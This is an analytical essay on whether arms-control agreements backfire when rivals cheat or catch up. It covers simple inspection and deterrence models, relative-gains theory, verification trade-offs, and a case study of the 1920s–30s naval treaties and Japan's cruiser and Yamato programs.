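# Does Arms-Control Restraint Fail When a Rival Uses the Agreement to Catch Up?

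## The claim and the comparison it needs

Arms control is cooperation between states that might one day fight each other. Larsen (2002), in *An Introduction to Arms Control*, applies the term to any agreement in which states accept rules on part of their military power, whether on how many weapons they own, where they keep them or how ready the weapons are to fire. Such agreements include the naval treaties of the 1920s and the Cold War agreements on nuclear tests, germ weapons and missiles. Arms control has declined recently. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) points out that this left no legally binding limit on either arsenal.

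Throughout that century, critics of arms control have objected that restraint helps whichever side is more willing to abuse it. But judging whether a rival "undermined" an agreement requires knowing what the agreement was for. In 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two founders of the modern theory, named three aims, which Larsen quotes: to make an unwanted war less likely, to hold down the costs and dangers of the arms competition, and to limit the destruction if war comes anyway. Larsen adds that in practice the first aim overshadowed the other two.

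Staying ahead is not on that list, which causes much of the dispute. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) denied that a Soviet gain was necessarily an American loss. If the weaker side acquires missiles that can survive a surprise attack, the stronger side's lead shrinks, but both sides are also less tempted to shoot first. A government that mainly wants to preserve its lead will still see those missiles as a defeat. Schelling even expected some good arms control to cost more money than it saved.

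### The claim at full strength

The fullest recent statement of the claim is in Dodge (2026), *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Dodge argues that democracies follow a treaty to the letter and also drop programs that might offend its "spirit", while authoritarian rivals exploit loopholes and, when those run out, violate the text. In Dodge's account, violators seldom face consequences because the democracy's leaders are slow to object. Those leaders have tied their reputations to the agreement, and no government likes telling voters that they are less safe than before.

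The most serious part of the argument is that restraint erodes the complying side's own abilities. The United States stopped nuclear testing in the 1990s and has kept to the terms of a comprehensive test ban that its Senate rejected. On Dodge's account, it has since lost much of its skill at developing and producing warheads, while Russia and China kept theirs. If that is right, the complying side not only lets its rival move forward but also loses the ability to follow if it later changes its mind.

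American officials now make a similar case. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that in many agreements one side had "earnestly abided by its commitments" while the other disregarded them (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). DiNanno added that China had used the years of binding American and Russian limits to expand its own arsenal. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) extend the suspicion to artificial intelligence and think Beijing favors international controls because it intends to cheat. Messmer (2026) takes the opposite view in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, arguing that the agreements that have now lapsed provided a stabilizing foundation for global security.

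### Alone, in step, or by treaty

The objection applies more strongly to some legal forms of restraint than to others. In unilateral restraint, one state holds back and its rival promises nothing, so the rival can race ahead without cheating.

In a reciprocal moratorium, each side holds back for as long as the other does. Schelling was writing during one, when the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons with no signed text and no right to inspect. He thought the moratorium held because each side expected the other to resume testing if it did. He also thought such an understanding lasts longer when it is all-or-nothing, because "no tests" is easy to recognize from outside, while two governments that each choose their own permitted test sizes and locations will soon disagree about what they are doing.

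*Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2009) calls a treaty "a formal agreement between sovereign states", usually in writing. A treaty can define terms, set up inspections and specify how a party may leave.

The line between arms-control agreements and voluntary restraint is blurry. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev answered with cuts of his own, but these commitments were at most politically binding. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that months before New START expired, President Putin proposed that both sides keep to its central limits for a year, and that President Trump did not take up the offer. Larsen counts even unilateral steps as arms control, while the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls "unilateral arms control" an oxymoron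 because arms control requires reciprocity. The label matters less than what each case is evidence of. Dodge's century of failure includes treaties, voluntary American cuts and the American test halt, but a bad experience with voluntary cuts is weak evidence about a treaty with inspectors.

### Five ways to gain

A rival can profit from restraint by at least five routes, and only the first requires it to break a promise in force.

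- Covert violation means secretly doing what the agreement forbids. Germany did so when it rearmed in defiance of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles.
- Permitted gain is advantage won in an area that the agreement leaves open. New START did not cover short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia, by DiNanno's account, holds thousands.
- Breakout means preparing while the agreement holds, then leaving it and moving fast. The standard example is the Soviet return to nuclear testing in September 1961, "on a very large scale" as Scoville (1977) puts it, after a pause of more than two years.
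- Convergence is the shrinking of a lead while everyone complies. Under a ceiling of 100 missiles, a state with 40 may lawfully build 60 more while the state with 100 stands still. Something like this happened with no ceiling at all after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when, by the count of Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States had 5,100 deliverable weapons and the Soviet Union 300. The magazine's story is that the Americans then stopped building while the Soviets pressed on. That is too neat, since *Arms Control and Arms Race* puts the American stockpile at about 18,000 warheads in 1960 and 32,000 by 1967, but the Soviet Union did close most of the gap.
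- Outsider gain goes to a state that the agreement does not bind. France and China stayed out of the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and, as Scoville notes, went on testing there.

The routes call for different remedies. Better inspection helps against covert violation and does nothing about convergence, which inspectors would certify as compliance.

### What a proof of cheating leaves open

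To find out whether restraint backfired in a given case, one has to ask:

1. Did the rival exploit the restraint, by any of the five routes?
2. Did it gain relative to the no-agreement baseline, meaning what both sides would probably have achieved without restraint?
3. Did the gain change anything military or political?

Most of the polemical literature stops after the opening question. Suppose a state has a four-year lead when it signs, meaning that its rival would need four years to reach its present capability. Ten years later it learns that the rival has cheated throughout and that the lead is down to two years. These facts don't prove the objection, because the agreement's effect depends on what the lead would have been without it. An open race, with full budgets and plenty of test results to spy on, might have cut the lead to one year, in which case the agreement left the cheat further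 behind. Or the leader's unrestrained program might have stretched the lead to six years, in which case the agreement shortened it by four.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, proposed measuring a treaty's depth against a baseline, by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and his co-authors compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has missed that the orchestras switched to easier pieces. States likewise tend to sign treaties they can keep without much effort, so a high rate of compliance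 may show only that the treaties required little.

The same reasoning applies to the pessimists' claims. The Heritage Foundation's *The Arms Race Myth* compares the 2,000 warheads the Soviet Union had when it signed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses with the more than 12,000 it had when it collapsed. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show how many warheads Moscow would have built if the United States had been free to deploy defenses. Moscow might have built even more, since one obvious way to beat a defense is to send more warheads.

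There is also a tension within the objection. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, is supposed to have remarked that the Soviets built up when America did, and "when we slow down, the Soviets build up" too (Arms Control Wonk (2014) has the full line). Dodge also argues that adversaries arm with little regard for what the United States does. If so, the rival would have built its new weapons anyway, and they belong in the baseline. The complying side's loss from restraint is then whatever it gave up and would otherwise have built, which may be large but is a different quantity from the rival's build-up. Yet Dodge also writes that Moscow took advantage of American restraint on missile defense to expand its arsenal, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that adversaries pay little regard to American choices.

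Baselines are guesses. Downs and his colleagues suggest using either the situation at signing or the trend in the years before it, and concede that both are crude. For weapons, historians can sometimes construct a better baseline from archived plans and budgets.

A real gain may still not matter. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, written for the US Congress, explains that because no treaty is fully verifiable, American officials in the 1970s asked only for high confidence of detecting a "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and offset it. The Reagan administration thought this too lax. A violation with no military value could still do political harm if Moscow appeared to break treaties at will, so the question must include political effects. People also disagree about which violations are militarily significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The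 Verification Issue* judged that Soviet violations often were, and gave a new intercontinental missile, the SS-25, as an example.

Much depends on what the complying side does once it knows of a violation. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960) includes among the possible responses military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and stronger measures that go beyond it. If a state can respond this way quickly, the violator's gain is temporary. But the state may not want to. In a Hudson Institute lecture to American diplomats, the speaker recalled reports that inspectors in Germany between the wars played down evidence of rearmament because their own governments were unprepared to deal with it. According to Woolf, many analysts during the Cold War likewise expected Washington to detect Soviet violations and then do nothing, because it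 would lack either the weapons or the will to respond.

### Bombs, yields and tests

Several of the historical cases involve nuclear weapons, and some basic physics makes them easier to judge. A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium. Each split releases neutrons that split more nuclei, and this chain reaction runs through the metal in about a millionth of a second, before the bomb blows itself apart. Physicists express the energy released, called the yield, as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tons of TNT.

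A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and heat heavy forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, which releases far more energy. Fission bombs run into practical difficulties at around half a megaton (a megaton is a million tons of TNT), but designers can make a hydrogen bomb about as large as they like. An American test in 1954 reached 15 megatons. This is why, before President Truman's 1950 decision, his advisers could treat the hydrogen bomb as a separate weapon that a country might choose not to build.

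Designers test to learn whether a new design works, what it yields and how light they can make it, since a missile can carry only so much. Schelling points out that tests also show what an explosion does to targets such as missile silos, radars and communications, a purpose that public debate tends to miss. A state that stops testing keeps the bombs it has but loses some of its confidence in new ones. If both sides really stop, the side that has tested more tends to benefit.

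A test in the atmosphere is hard to hide. The wind carries radioactive debris across borders, where aircraft can collect it on filters and chemists can learn much about the bomb from it. Distant instruments pick up the pressure wave, and satellites detect the flash. When a test is underground, the rock traps most of the debris, so monitors rely mainly on seismometers, the instruments that record earthquakes. *Seismic verification of nuclear-testing treaties*, a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress, reduces the technical problem to how small an explosion seismologists can detect with high confidence and how accurately they can measure its yield. The detection threshold is the smallest violation that monitors are likely to notice. A tester can try to stay under it by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large cavity that muffles the shock. The United States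 now accuses China of decoupling. Schelling, who watched the idea upset the test-ban talks of his day, expected that someone would always find a new trick the year after monitors had solved the last one.

A country can also be wrongly accused of breaking an agreement. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Because nobody can predict a yield exactly, it allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year under what van der Vink and Paine call the "whoops" clause. American analysts nevertheless charged the Soviet Union with exceeding the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, traced incorrect charges of this kind to overestimates of Soviet yields. The analysts had not properly allowed for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites.

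## What theory predicts about cheating and catching up

The American scholars who developed arms control theory around 1960 had almost no nuclear agreements to learn from, and they feared large-scale cheating. Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser, reported that many Western experts thought the Soviet Union could build a decisive missile force with little risk of discovery. He added that some experts feared Soviet duplicity so much that no level of inspection would reassure them (quoted in Miller 1984, *Politics over Promise*).

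Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) treated cheating as a calculated choice that a government makes when it expects to gain. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* recounts that their circle already accepted monitoring that caught militarily significant violations in time, the standard American officials later used in the 1970s. Schelling and Halperin expected that after a suspected breach, two sovereign states would keep negotiating over what the rules meant, why one side had strayed and what would happen if it continued, rather than have the rules enforced as police enforce the law.

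### When cheating pays

The simplest model of inspection needs three quantities. Let p be the chance that the other side detects a violation, g the cheat's gain if nobody notices, and c the cost of being caught. A calculating state cheats when

(1 − p)g > pc

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. Suppose g is 10 and c is 30, in whatever units the state uses to value its security. If p is 0.1, the state expects to gain 9 and lose 3, so it cheats. At 0.25 both sides equal 7.5, and above that the expected loss is larger, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they miss almost three violations in four.

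The break-even detection chance is g/(g + c), so it rises with the gain from cheating. If g is 90 instead of 10, inspectors need a detection chance above 0.75. Schelling warned that cheating has larger consequences in a world with few weapons. A few hidden bombs that would add little to an arsenal of thousands might let their owner dominate a disarmed world. But Perry (1977) observed in *The Faces of Verification* that an agreement may need no verification if violations would be obvious or unimportant.

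Among other simplifications, the model treats detection as a single chance event, although most weapons programs take years. If monitors have a 10 percent chance of finding a program in any one year, they have a 27 percent chance of finding it within three, which is enough to deter cheating in the first example. The model also treats p and g as independent, although a bigger violation usually brings a bigger gain and is easier to detect. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Strait 1989) allows for inspection to lower the value of cheating as well as raise the chance of detection. A program that has to stay small and scattered is worth less even if nobody finds it.

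The model also leaves out false alarms. The overestimates of Soviet test yields show that an honest state can be accused of cheating, and a state that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to comply. But the weakest number in the model is probably c, because it depends on what the victim decides.

### After detection, what?

Iklé had raised this problem in 1960 and returned to it in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" He argued that detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). He doubted that world opinion would do much, since the public forgets quickly. Economic and political sanctions might restrain a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them to protect a policy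 it cared about more.

That left military responses. Ikle thought that merely restoring the earlier military position would be a weak deterrent, because a violator would gain if undetected and be no worse off if caught ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). In the inspection model, this makes c roughly zero, so cheating is worthwhile at any p below 1. Ikle therefore wanted the victim to be visibly ready to arm enough to leave the violator worse off than before. That requires a government to accept higher defense spending and a sharper arms competition, both of which it probably signed the agreement to avoid.

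Forty years later, Roberts found more tools for dealing with violations. Treaties now had commissions and inspectorates, and the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to shift North Korea's position during its first nuclear crisis. Treaties with more members also created a new problem, because a violation may threaten few countries beyond the violator's neighbors. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's.

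The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* tries to answer Ikle using history. It examines why deterrence failed in four cases: Germany's violation of the Versailles treaty, the Soviet Union's radar at Krasnoyarsk, and violations by Iraq and North Korea. These cases can show how responses go wrong, but because all four governments cheated, they cannot show how often the prospect of a response kept a government from cheating.

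### How much of a lead a cheat can take

A government that is ahead will want to know the cost of cheating in time. American officials made estimates of this sort in 1961, when they asked how far secret Soviet testing could get. Suppose the leader has a 24-month lead and both sides agree to stop. The rival then cheats at full speed, closing one month of the gap every month. The leader needs six months to detect this and six more to get its own program moving again. By then the rival has closed 12 months of the gap, and 12 remain. If it cheats at half speed, it closes six and 18 remain. In general:

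remaining lead = original lead − speed × (time to detect + time to respond)

Responding a month sooner protects as much of the lead as detecting cheating a month sooner, although debates about verification are mostly about detection. Slow cheating can also erode the lead as much as fast cheating if it is harder to detect. A half-speed program that goes unnoticed for 18 months takes as much of the lead as a full-speed program found after six.

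The leader still has to compare this result with the no-agreement baseline. Suppose both sides comply for four years, with the lead steady at 24 months, and the rival cheats at full speed for the fifth. The leader again ends up with a 12-month lead.

| What the lead would have done without an agreement | Lead after five years without it | Lead after five years with it | Effect of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
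| Shrunk by 3 months a year | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months gained |
| Stayed the same | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months lost |
| Grown by 3 months a year | 39 months | 12 months | 27 months lost |

The rival's conduct is the same in every row. In the top row the leader is better off for having signed with a cheat.

All of this assumes that the leader can restart in six months no matter how long it has been idle. Dodge's argument about lost American warhead skills implies that this response time grows under an agreement. If it grew from six months to 18, a rival cheating at full speed would erase the whole lead.

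### Do agreements lull democracies?

Besides letting skills decay, an agreement may lead a democracy to spend less on defense. According to the "lulling" hypothesis, voters take a signed agreement to mean that the danger has passed, and their representatives cut defense spending, while a closed government faces no such pressure. Gallagher reports that the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of American critics of détente, accused the Soviet Union of using the missile agreements of the 1970s to lull Americans. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who had advised on those negotiations, complained in the 1980s that quibbles over Soviet violations distracted from the real issue, the state of American forces after two decades of arms control.

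Sean Lynn-Jones tested whether agreements lull states into arming less in *Superpower Arms Control*, a 1987 collection edited by Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass. He also considered whether agreements stimulate arming, and found the record too mixed to support lulling as a general rule. Carnesale and Haass concluded that arms control had been less promising than its supporters hoped and less dangerous than its critics feared.

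It is hard to tell whether arms-control agreements lull a country into spending less on its military. American military spending fell in the years around the first missile agreements, but the United States was also leaving Vietnam, and a public tired of military spending may favor both treaties and budget cuts without the treaties causing the cuts.

The evidence that the American military stayed alert is clearer. Miller recounts that Kennedy settled for a partial test ban in 1963 because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff to support a complete one. Bunn (1990), in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, concedes to the critics that negotiations often serve to justify new weapons as bargaining chips. According to Gallagher, the agreements of the 1970s provoked a backlash that helped bring to power officials who wanted American superiority. A complacent public would be unlikely to have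 voted that way. Still, the backlash took most of a decade, and the leader in the example above had only two years to spare.

A better reason to expect slow responses may be that ratified treaties are hard to abandon. Bunn points out that President Reagan could abandon an unratified missile agreement with moderate political damage but found it politically impossible to undo the ratified treaty on missile defenses. Bunn considers this a merit, because ratification makes it harder for either side to reverse course. But a government with no opposition or free press probably faces less backlash at home for breaking its word, in which case a treaty constrains the democracy more.

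### When the rival gains more

A deal can fail even if nobody cheats and both sides would benefit, because one of them fears that the other will benefit more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this worry into a formula in 1988. A state's utility from a deal is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much it minds the difference. Suppose a deal is worth 4 to the leader and 7 to the rival. The leader's utility is 4 − 3k, so it signs if k is below about 1.33 and refuses if k is above. Grieco expected k to be higher between enemies than between allies, but never zero.

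In one of two replies published in 1991, Duncan Snidal showed that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most when there are only two states, and that this effect weakens quickly as the number grows. A state that turns down a good deal to avoid falling behind one partner may fall behind all the others. This is less reassuring when only two powers are competing, as was nearly the case in the Cold War.

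Robert Powell asked where k comes from. In his model, states care only about their own welfare, but one state can use its larger gain today to attack the other tomorrow. If war would be too destructive to tempt either state, both accept unequal gains. If the state that gains more might still be tempted to attack, the other refuses the deal. So a rival's larger gain prevents a mutually beneficial deal when the rival could turn that gain into successful force or threats. This seems the most useful answer for weapons, because it makes the objection to unequal gains depend on the military facts. Schelling had reasoned similarly that Americans could be complacent about the first Soviet satellite because their arsenal was already too large for any single Soviet advance to upset the balance.

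Schelling also noticed that narrow agreements make the problem worse. Almost any single limit favors one side, which is why some governments pursue arms control for advantage, as both superpowers did in the missile talks. The biases tend to cancel out in a larger package, though it has more to monitor.

### Why states refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses a model to explain why states so rarely agree to good monitoring, even though it can make cheating unprofitable. In each round, one state can pay to arm in secret, with some chance of success. A second state may find out through its own spying, and is more likely to if the first lets inspectors in. The first state complies if the chance of exposure, multiplied by what it would then lose, is at least as large as its expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming. This resembles the simple inspection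 model, except that part of the punishment is losing the benefits of the deal, so a more generous deal gives the first state more reason to comply.

The model has a surprising implication. If inspection revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring the watching state would learn of a violation at once and respond exactly as quickly, or as slowly, as it would have done with no agreement. It would risk nothing militarily by signing, and both sides would save money. (That holds only if the agreement has not slowed its response, which is what believers in lulling deny.)

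Inspectors who check a base for forbidden missiles also learn how to attack it. A workable deal needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of transparency meets both conditions.

A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programs and also guarded Saddam's life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly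 used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

A 1951 CIA report recognized this trade-off, observing that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder and American disclosures more likely. But governments can also use inspection as an excuse. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, suspected that states unwilling to bargain over their weapons might prefer to disagree about inspection, because it was more abstract and revealed less about their real strategic concerns. If so, the trade-off caused fewer of the failed talks than the record suggests.

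Miller puts more weight on domestic politics and notes that, partly because the Pentagon was opposed, Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban on multiple-warhead missiles. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition is so troublesome only because safe inspections cannot satisfy the hawks. This reply doesn't explain opposition from officials who simply want the weapon. Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but we can't tell from that figure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

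States may have signed arms-control agreements mostly in areas where they could detect violations from outside or safely let inspectors in. If so, a good record of compliance in those areas may not carry over to others.

### Technology with civilian uses

The trade-off gets worse when a weapon resembles something civilians use. Coe and Vaynman expect warships, which are large and look like nothing else, to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar military value. In 1921 British officials considering limits on air forces worried about "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, which made violations harder to recognize and shortened the warning time.

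Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, start from the premise that states want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of technology. They argue that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so two other properties matter more. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how intrusive inspections must be. The other is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else inspectors will see. Agreement is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread in both. Any scheme for verifying limits on AI has to face this difficulty.

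Negotiators can sometimes make an agreement easier to verify by choosing which activities it covers, as they can with nuclear weapons. Plants that make the uranium or plutonium for a bomb are usually large, few and slow. Turning the material into a weapon takes less space and time, and a state can pass the work off as conventional explosives testing at a military base. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspectors at those bases might have gathered information about targets for a later attack.

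Governments could also restrict the civilian technology itself. Coe and Vaynman suggest in a footnote that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have made limits on mechanized armies verifiable by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Spies could have monitored that ban without inspectors, but it would have meant giving up civilian cars and trucks.

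## The naval treaties and German rearmament between the wars

In 1921 admirals still judged a navy by its capital ships (battleships and the faster, more thinly armored battle cruisers). The United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build more of them, and all three were short of money. Japan's naval budget had grown nearly fivefold in four years (Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons*). The American government invited its rivals to Washington, and in February 1922 five powers signed a treaty (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*).

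The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers, which most officers still regarded as experimental, had their own ceilings in the same 5:5:3 proportion. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but each country could build as many as it liked. The three Pacific powers also agreed to build no new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa, but Hawaii was exempt. There were no inspectors, so each navy reported its own ships, and the others relied on naval attachés and on the difficulty of hiding a battleship during the years it took to build.

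Japan's admirals had wanted 70 percent of American strength. They reckoned that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would need to be about 50 percent larger than theirs. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 43 percent larger, which is too little, and at 60 percent it would be 67 percent larger, which is enough. They accepted 60 percent in exchange for the ban on bases. Without proper docks and stores in the Philippines, an American fleet would arrive there worn out and unable to repair damage.

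A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The parties also agreed not to start building replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). After further scrapping, the United States and Britain had 15 capital ships each and Japan had nine. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and both treaties' main limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

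### How Japan gained

Japan cheated, but on a modest scale. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, the naval staff approved additions to the Myoko-class cruisers that it knew would push them about 500 tons over the 10,000-ton limit. The ships came out at about 11,250 tons, so bad weight estimates seem to account for more of the excess than the deliberate additions do. Japan cheated more boldly with the Mogami class of the 1930s, which it reported at 8,500 tons but which actually displaced about 11,000, according to Wikipedia's *Mogami-class cruiser*. Across the two classes, of four ships each, Japan hid about 15,000 tons, equivalent to one and a half cruisers at the limit.

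Japan gained more by building what the treaties allowed. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Imperial Navy, wrote that Japan took the world lead in heavy cruisers, which were faster, longer-ranged and more heavily gunned than the American ones. The navy meant them as substitutes for the battleships the treaties barred it from building (quoted in Costlow). Some of that superiority came from exceeding the treaty weight limit, but much came from effort.

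Meanwhile the United States built well below its own limits. In 1934 the Senate voted 65 to 18 to bring the navy up to treaty strength within seven years. TIME reported that this would take an aircraft carrier, 65 destroyers and 30 submarines, at a cost of $750 million to $1 billion. The Americans still had plenty of destroyers from the First World War, so they mostly lacked modern ships. But no treaty had stopped them from building replacements in the 1920s.

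Japanese designers began work on the Yamato-class battleships in 1934, while the treaty limits held, and shipbuilders laid down the first in November 1937, ten months after the limits lapsed. The ships displaced more than 60,000 tons and had 18-inch guns. Japanese planners hoped to offset American numbers with ships that the United States could not match without building ones too wide for the Panama Canal. The naval historian John Maurer, in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, notes that Japan hid the ships' firepower and armor from foreign intelligence, and that they were the most powerful battleships in the world when they joined the fleet. Japan completed two, and American carrier aircraft sank both.

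Japan kept the designs secret, but it left the treaties openly. In November 1934 Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee, promised money for "five ships for each three laid down by Japan" if Tokyo wrecked the treaty, according to *America and Japan*, a newspaper report archived by Papers Past. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that when the Japanese delegates walked out of the last naval conference in January 1936, American and British leaders were calm because they expected to win any arms race.

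### What each side could have afforded

Whether the treaties helped Japan depends on what the two navies would have built without them. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* gives the figures for the start of the talks, and StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* compares the weight of shells the battle fleets could fire after the 1930 cuts.

| Measure | Japan as a share of the United States |
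|---|---|
| Economic output when the talks began | 18% |
| Capital ships when the talks began | 55% |
| Capital-ship tonnage allowed in 1922 | 60% |
| Weight of heavy shells the battle fleets could fire, after 1930 | 58% |
| Ratio the Japanese navy wanted | 70% |

Japan did extremely well relative to what the two economies could support. Its output was less than a fifth of America's, yet the treaty allowed it a battle fleet three-fifths the size. Japanese officials knew how weak their position was. Before the talks, they had planned to build eight new battleships and eight new battle cruisers. Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, who had designed the plan, privately admitted that there was no chance of completing it and that he wanted an excuse to scrap it. When he asked Tokyo for guidance during the talks, the navy's leaders replied that it was "obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the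 United States numerically."

But the United States could have built far more ships than Congress was willing to buy. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes a public tired of war and a Congress that would not have supported a vigorous build-up. Congress had authorized a huge program in 1916, but later Congresses probably would not have paid to finish it. If, without the treaty, the United States had left its program half-built and Japan had kept building until its money ran out, Japan might well have ended up with more than 60 percent. The treaty therefore probably did little harm to the American position in battleships and may have helped it.

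Similar reasoning applies to the ban on fortifying Pacific bases. Eric Edelman, a former senior Pentagon official writing for the think tank CSBA, says that the ban caused the American navy severe operational problems. Maurer agrees that it gave Japan dominance of the western Pacific, but thinks that Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes was right to make the trade, because Congress would not have funded the bases in peacetime anyway. Later events support Hughes. In 1939, more than two years after the ban had lapsed, the House of Representatives voted down money to improve the harbor at Guam.

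This comparison is weaker for the 1930s. By then Japan's government was spending heavily on arms, and the American government had begun to use shipbuilding to fight unemployment. An unrestrained race starting in 1931 might have favored the United States sooner, but this is uncertain because the Depression had also made Congress careful with money.

### Did the treaties weaken the democracies?

Robert Kaufman makes the main scholarly case that they did in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990). In passages that Costlow quotes or cites, Kaufman points out that American naval building failed to keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938. He argues that American restraint did not inspire restraint in Tokyo and may have tempted the Imperial Navy into an unlimited race. He also argues that Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships because it expected the next conference to limit or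 scrap them. This explanation is more specific than the usual claim that treaties lull voters, and more plausible, since even a legislator who isn't complacent has reason to avoid buying a ship that may soon be scrapped. Similarly, the prospect of further cuts made the British Admiralty reluctant to ask for more carriers.

Costlow uses this history to argue that the treaties contributed to Pearl Harbor. In September 1941 Japanese officials prepared a paper for their leaders warning that the American navy would surpass Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would eventually have to give in without a fight. Japan therefore had a reason to attack soon. Costlow blames the naval limits for creating Japan's temporary advantage and slow British and American rearmament for prolonging it.

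The second half of that charge is stronger than the first. By 1941 the limits had been gone for almost five years, and while they were in force they had allowed the United States a battle fleet two-thirds larger than Japan's. Costlow's own first lesson also weakens the charge. Arms control, in that account, mostly ratifies decisions that governments have already made, and British and American politicians were cutting naval budgets before anyone met in Washington. If so, much of the later weakness would have occurred without a treaty. The two claims can be partly reconciled if the treaty made the cuts harder to reverse, which is roughly Maurer's view. He calls it a serious blunder that British and American leaders tried to preserve the treaty system in the 1930s when they should have treated its collapse as a warning.

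The 1941 paper also shows that a temporary gain can be dangerous. American shipyards were about to erase Japan's advantage, which was an argument in Tokyo for using it quickly. In the earlier formula for how much of a lead survives cheating, the time to detect Japan's build-up was close to zero because most of it was visible, but the time to respond was several years.

Other historians put more weight on politics than on ship counts. Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, distinguishes arms control that comes with a settlement of the underlying dispute from arms control that only sets technical limits. The Washington conference attempted the first kind. Alongside the naval treaty, the powers signed agreements to consult in a crisis and to respect the territory of China, which Japan and the United States were most likely to fight over. On this view, the limits worked while the settlement held.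 After Japanese officers seized Manchuria in 1931, no ratio of battleships could have satisfied both sides.

Asada's evidence complicates this, because part of the Japanese navy rejected the settlement from the start. Kato Tomosaburo thought the ratio favored Japan, since it limited a country that could otherwise outbuild Japan many times over. Kato Kanji, a senior officer, wept when Japan accepted the ratio and declared that war with America had begun. Asada found it ironic that Japan based its defense policy on the idea that war with the United States was inevitable just when the treaty had left neither navy able to attack the other. The officers who resented the limits gained influence over the next decade. In February 1936 rebel soldiers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had opposed the military's spending demands and had told a newspaper he would keep doing so even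 without a treaty.

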